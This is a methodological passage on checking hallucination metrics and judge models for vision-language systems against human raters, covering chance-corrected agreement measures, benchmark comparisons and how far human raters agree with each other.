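Raters should also work without seeing the metric's verdict. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four people instead rated how appropriate a judge model's verdicts were for 250 answers. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 with human judgement, but people who see a verdict first may accept one they would not have reached on their own. The judge also graded general answer quality, not hallucination.

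### Single answers, rates and rankings

Researchers can compare a metric with human raters answer by answer, or only on the totals for each model. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared totals for seven models that answered questions about aerial and satellite images. Experts rated 300 random answers from each model, and two automatic checkers graded the answers to all 2,023 questions. One checker, the large online model Qwen-VL-Max, also received the reference answers. The other, a smaller Qwen2-VL model fine-tuned for the task, did not.

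The table shows the share of answers that contain a hallucination, calculated from the published hallucination-free rates. The experts gave half a point to answers they could not decide on.

| Model | Experts | Qwen-VL-Max | Fine-tuned Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 31% | 36% | 24% |
| VHM | 32% | 39% | 26% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32% | 30% | 13% |
| LHRS-Bot-Nova | 33% | 37% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 47% | 50% | 29% |
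| GeoChat | 56% | 60% | 31% |
| LHRS-Bot | 64% | 63% | 44% |

The small checker reports an average rate of 28%, compared with the experts' 42%, but it ranks the models in a similar order. Its rank correlation with the experts is 0.89, slightly higher than the 0.82 for Qwen-VL-Max, whose rates are far more accurate. Both checkers belong to the Qwen family, and both ranked Qwen2-VL first, while the experts ranked it third. However, the experts' top four models are too close together to show whether the checkers favoured a model from their own family.

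Totals can also look right because errors cancel out. When judging LLaVA-1.5's answers, Qwen-VL-Max accepted more answers about whether objects exist than the experts did (66% against 56%) and fewer about their attributes (35% against 49%), so its overall acceptance rate was only three points below theirs. A developer who wants to find and correct individual hallucinations needs agreement on individual answers, which these totals do not measure.

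### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to check a metric on single answers is to calculate how often it agrees with the raters. This can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. If 10% of answers contain a hallucination, a metric that never flags one agrees with the raters 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

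Chance agreement depends on how often the raters and the judge use each label. The raters here accept 90% of answers and the judge accepts all of them, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

The next table compares this judge with two hypothetical judges on 100 answers, 10 of them hallucinated. Each judge agrees with the raters on 90.

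| | Never objects | Catches half | Catches most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 0 of 90 | 5 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 72% | 90% |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common hallucinations are. If the last judge kept the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.80 on a set where half the answers are hallucinated, but 0.24 where only 2% are. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

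For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for sets dominated by one label and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK is twice the agreement rate, minus 1, so it cannot distinguish the three judges in the table. AC1 even gives the highest score to the judge that never flags a hallucination. Neither alternative solves the problem of a judge that misses rare hallucinations.

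*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of bad answers that a judge catches and the share of good answers that it accepts. This average does not change with the number of hallucinations in the set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. It assumes that the human labels are correct, whereas kappa treats the human labels and the judge's labels equally. It is safest to report all four counts (hallucinations caught and missed, correct answers accepted and flagged), because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

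The choice of measure makes a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on text. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, raw agreement was between 34 and 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the reference labels 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The average gap was 24 points on a second benchmark and 10 on a third, so readers cannot calculate kappa by subtracting a fixed amount from raw agreement.

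### CHAIR and human preference

Rohrbach and colleagues compared CHAIR with human ratings when they introduced it in 2018. They had online workers rate five models' captions for 500 images according to preference, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Three workers scored the captions for each image, and the researchers averaged their scores.

For each image, "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" correlated the human scores of five captions with their scores on a wording measure such as CIDEr, then averaged the correlations over all images. It repeated this after adding 1 − CHAIR to the wording measure, to give captions more points for having fewer hallucinated objects.

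| Wording measure | Alone | With CHAIR-s | With CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons. They are small partly because CHAIR could affect only some of the images. The five models hallucinated in 7% to 14% of their captions on the full test set, so even if no two models had hallucinated on the same image, about half the images would have had five captions without a hallucinated object. On those images, CHAIR adds the same amount to every caption's score and leaves the correlation unchanged.

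The study supports the claim that hallucinated objects make captions less appealing. It is weaker evidence that CHAIR detects them correctly, because the workers scored captions by preference rather than accuracy. A worker may dislike an accurate caption for being dull, or forgive an invented bench in an otherwise good one. Testing detection would require raters to check each named object against the image, as Kaul and colleagues later did for a sample of longer descriptions.

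The captions in the 2018 study were also single sentences, so its correlations provide little evidence about 300-word descriptions, in which words such as "orange" and "seated" cause many more miscounts.

### Six benchmarks compared

The table gives the full results of the 2024 evaluation by Yan and colleagues. The evaluation covered 20 model versions and counted AMBER's yes/no questions and its caption test as separate benchmarks. "Valid items" is the share of sampled items that passed the manual check. The other three indicators are correlations between sets of model scores.

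| Benchmark | Task | Repeated | Reworded | Valid items | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.96 |
| AMBER questions | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 90% | 0.93 |
| AMBER captions | description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 74% | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 76% | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | free-form answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 79% | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | free-form answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 88% | 0.79 |

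No benchmark does well on all four criteria. The yes/no tests agree most closely with human raters but are the least stable under rewording, which for these tests meant negating the questions. The caption tests have the most faulty items, which a manual check identified by looking for references that contained errors or omitted important objects.

The last column is easy to misread because people judged different material for each benchmark. For POPE, they judged the same yes/no replies that the program had marked, and people and programs nearly always agree on those. POPE's 0.96 is not evidence that it predicts errors in descriptions, because nobody compared its scores with human ratings of descriptions.

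The comparison was harder for the caption tests because the raters counted any inconsistency with the image, while AMBER's caption score and OpenCHAIR count only mentions of objects that are absent from the image. AMBER still reached 0.88, which suggests that models with more object errors also tend to make more errors of other kinds. OpenCHAIR reached only 0.68 despite its open vocabulary.

MMHal-Bench and GAVIE depend on a judge model, and Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o for both. The figures they report may not hold with other judges, particularly on MMHal-Bench, whose ratings other researchers have disputed.

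The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 20 model versions. The standard 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.34 to 0.86 for OpenCHAIR, 0.46 to 0.90 for MMHal-Bench and 0.54 to 0.91 for GAVIE, so the order of these three metrics is uncertain. The intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the versions are closely related and don't provide independent evidence.

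The choice of models can make a benchmark look better than it would in current use. On HQH, Yan and colleagues' own benchmark, the models in this group hallucinated in 40% to 86% of their answers. A rough measure can rank models that differ this much but still fail to rank two that are three points apart. Most of these models date from 2023, so the correlations may be lower for a group of 2026 models that are similar to each other.

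HQH was the only benchmark that combined high stability with high agreement in these tests. However, its makers designed it after finding the weaknesses of the others, and they tested it with their own indicators. A replication by another group, with newer models and new raters, would be stronger evidence.

### Recent checks of judge models

More recent studies mostly compare judge models with people answer by answer. They differ in what the judge had to decide:

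- Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, used GPT-4 to label answers to visual questions as hallucinated or not. It compared each answer with a reference and did not see the image.
- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, had three judges look for hallucinations in answers about aerial and satellite images. The judges saw the image and a reference answer.
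- Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three judges decide whether YouTube videos supported the claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited them. The judges read transcripts and other text about the videos.
- Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026), in *Modality Maturity Index*, had Gemini 3 Flash grade text, images, audio and video that models had produced on request. This measures whether the output is correct, not whether it contains a hallucination.

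| Study | Judge | Human-labelled sample | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | 200 answers | 97% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 100 answers | 95% | κ = 0.89 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-max | the same 100 | 75% | κ = 0.50 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini-3-pro | the same 100 | 67% | κ = 0.32 |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | three judges | 102 and 101 claims | 80% to 95% | – |
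| Patel and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 1,499 outputs | 70.8% | π = 0.41 |

Scott's pi (π) is similar to kappa, but assumes that both sides use each label equally often.

The 97% agreement in the first row looks less impressive given the low hallucination rate. Across the eight models that Kogilathota and colleagues tested, GPT-4 marked about 11% of answers as hallucinated. At that rate, 22 of the 200 sampled answers would be hallucinated, and a judge that marked none as hallucinated would agree with people 89% of the time. GPT-4 disagreed with the human consensus on six answers. If all six were missed hallucinations, it detected only 16 of the 22, or 73%, although kappa would still be about 0.83. The disagreements are more likely to be misses than false alarms, because the researchers used lenient criteria to limit false alarms.

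"Hallucination" also has a broad meaning in that study. About two-thirds of the questions had yes/no answers, and some were maths problems, so many of the labels just record a wrong answer. The result is therefore weak support for using GPT-4 to find errors in long descriptions.

### Judges that agree with each other

Liu and colleagues' results show why agreement between judges cannot replace human labels. They compared each of three judges with the other two on answers where those two agreed. Qwen3-max matched the other judges 90% of the time but human labels only 75% of the time. For Gemini-3-pro, the figures were 79% and 67%. Only GPT-5.2 agreed with people about as often (95%) as with the other judges (93%).

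Leaving out answers on which the other two judges disagree removes many hard cases and makes agreement between judges look better. The human-labelled sample may also have been harder than average. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max must have disagreed on at least 20 of its 100 answers, since one was wrong on 5 and the other on 25, whereas they disagreed on about 12% of the full set.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Of the eight unmodified models in the study, LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest hallucination rate according to Gemini-3-pro (67%) and the lowest according to GPT-5.2 (49%). The researchers' own method lowered another model's rate from 53% to 41% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but hardly changed it when Gemini-3-pro was. GPT-5.2's verdicts agreed more closely with the human labels, though 100 answers are too few to check GPT-5.2's accuracy for each model separately.

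### When raters and judges follow different rules

Patel and colleagues had the largest sample and one of the lowest agreement rates, but their comparison was among the most demanding. The judge graded each output against a list of written criteria, and the researchers counted the output as correct only if it met all of them. The human raters never saw the criteria and judged each output with the full response in view. Accepting grades somewhat below perfect raised agreement to 73.2% at most, so the strict cut-off explains little of the gap.

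A small review of disagreements between the judge and human raters found several causes. In some cases the judge made an error, such as mistaking a 30-second audio file for a 20-second one. In others, the criteria did not cover every good way to meet an open-ended request. When the judge was more lenient than people, the request usually involved editing a picture or video, and the result no longer matched the original. The judge had also received the original, so missing information does not explain these cases.

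The overall pi of 0.41 is higher than the pi for text (0.34), images (0.28) and video (0.31), but lower than for audio (0.45). Combining the four balanced correct and incorrect outputs more evenly, which lowered chance agreement. For a reader who plans to use a judge on one kind of output, the figure for that kind is more useful than the overall one.

### Agreement among the raters

Human raters also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any metric can match them. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two raters agree on 82% of answers, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect metric would agree with either rater 90% of the time, and with the majority of three raters 97% of the time.

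A metric can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found this with text. Three people labelled each of 1,994 items, with an average kappa of 0.80 between pairs of raters, and the best judge models reached 0.81 with them. Of the 54 judge models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also met the paper's standard for kappa.

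Kogilathota and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89 among their three experts. This is high, probably in part because many of the questions had short, definite answers. In the study of video citations, two people first labelled 49 claims to check that the instructions worked, and they agreed on 87.8% of them. Each then labelled a larger sample separately. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 82% of the time and with the other 94%. The two samples contained different claims, so the gap may come from the claims, the people or both.

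Many of those disagreements seem to concern exaggeration. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first human rater accepted, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to its stricter standard for overstated claims. Strictness greatly affects the result, since the share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% depending on the judge. Human labels can show which judge is too strict only if the raters agree on where exaggeration begins.

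Their samples also contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. This balance provides enough unsupported claims to test a judge, but they are much rarer in the full set of 11,943, so the agreement rates do not apply to the full set unless the researchers reweight them.

Agreement also depends on where the errors come from. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, three people marked the hallucinated passages in each of 20,000 answers. They agreed most on errors that people had deliberately invented, and least on randomly chosen model answers. A metric that matches raters well on deliberate errors may do worse on ordinary output, where it is less clear what counts as an error.

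Raters find it harder to agree on which words are wrong than on whether an answer contains an invention. In one example, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing. All three raters marked the answer as containing an invention, but one marked the whole answer and the others marked separate parts of it. On average, two raters both marked only about 59% of the text that at least one of them had marked.

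*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built programs to find the hallucinated passages in this dataset. The best average overlap with the human marks was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best average correlation with the share of raters who had marked each character was 0.58. These scores could be much higher, but 1 is not a realistic target because the raters disagree with each other. In the sheep example, a program that copied any one of the three raters exactly would overlap with each of the other two by only 54% to 66%.
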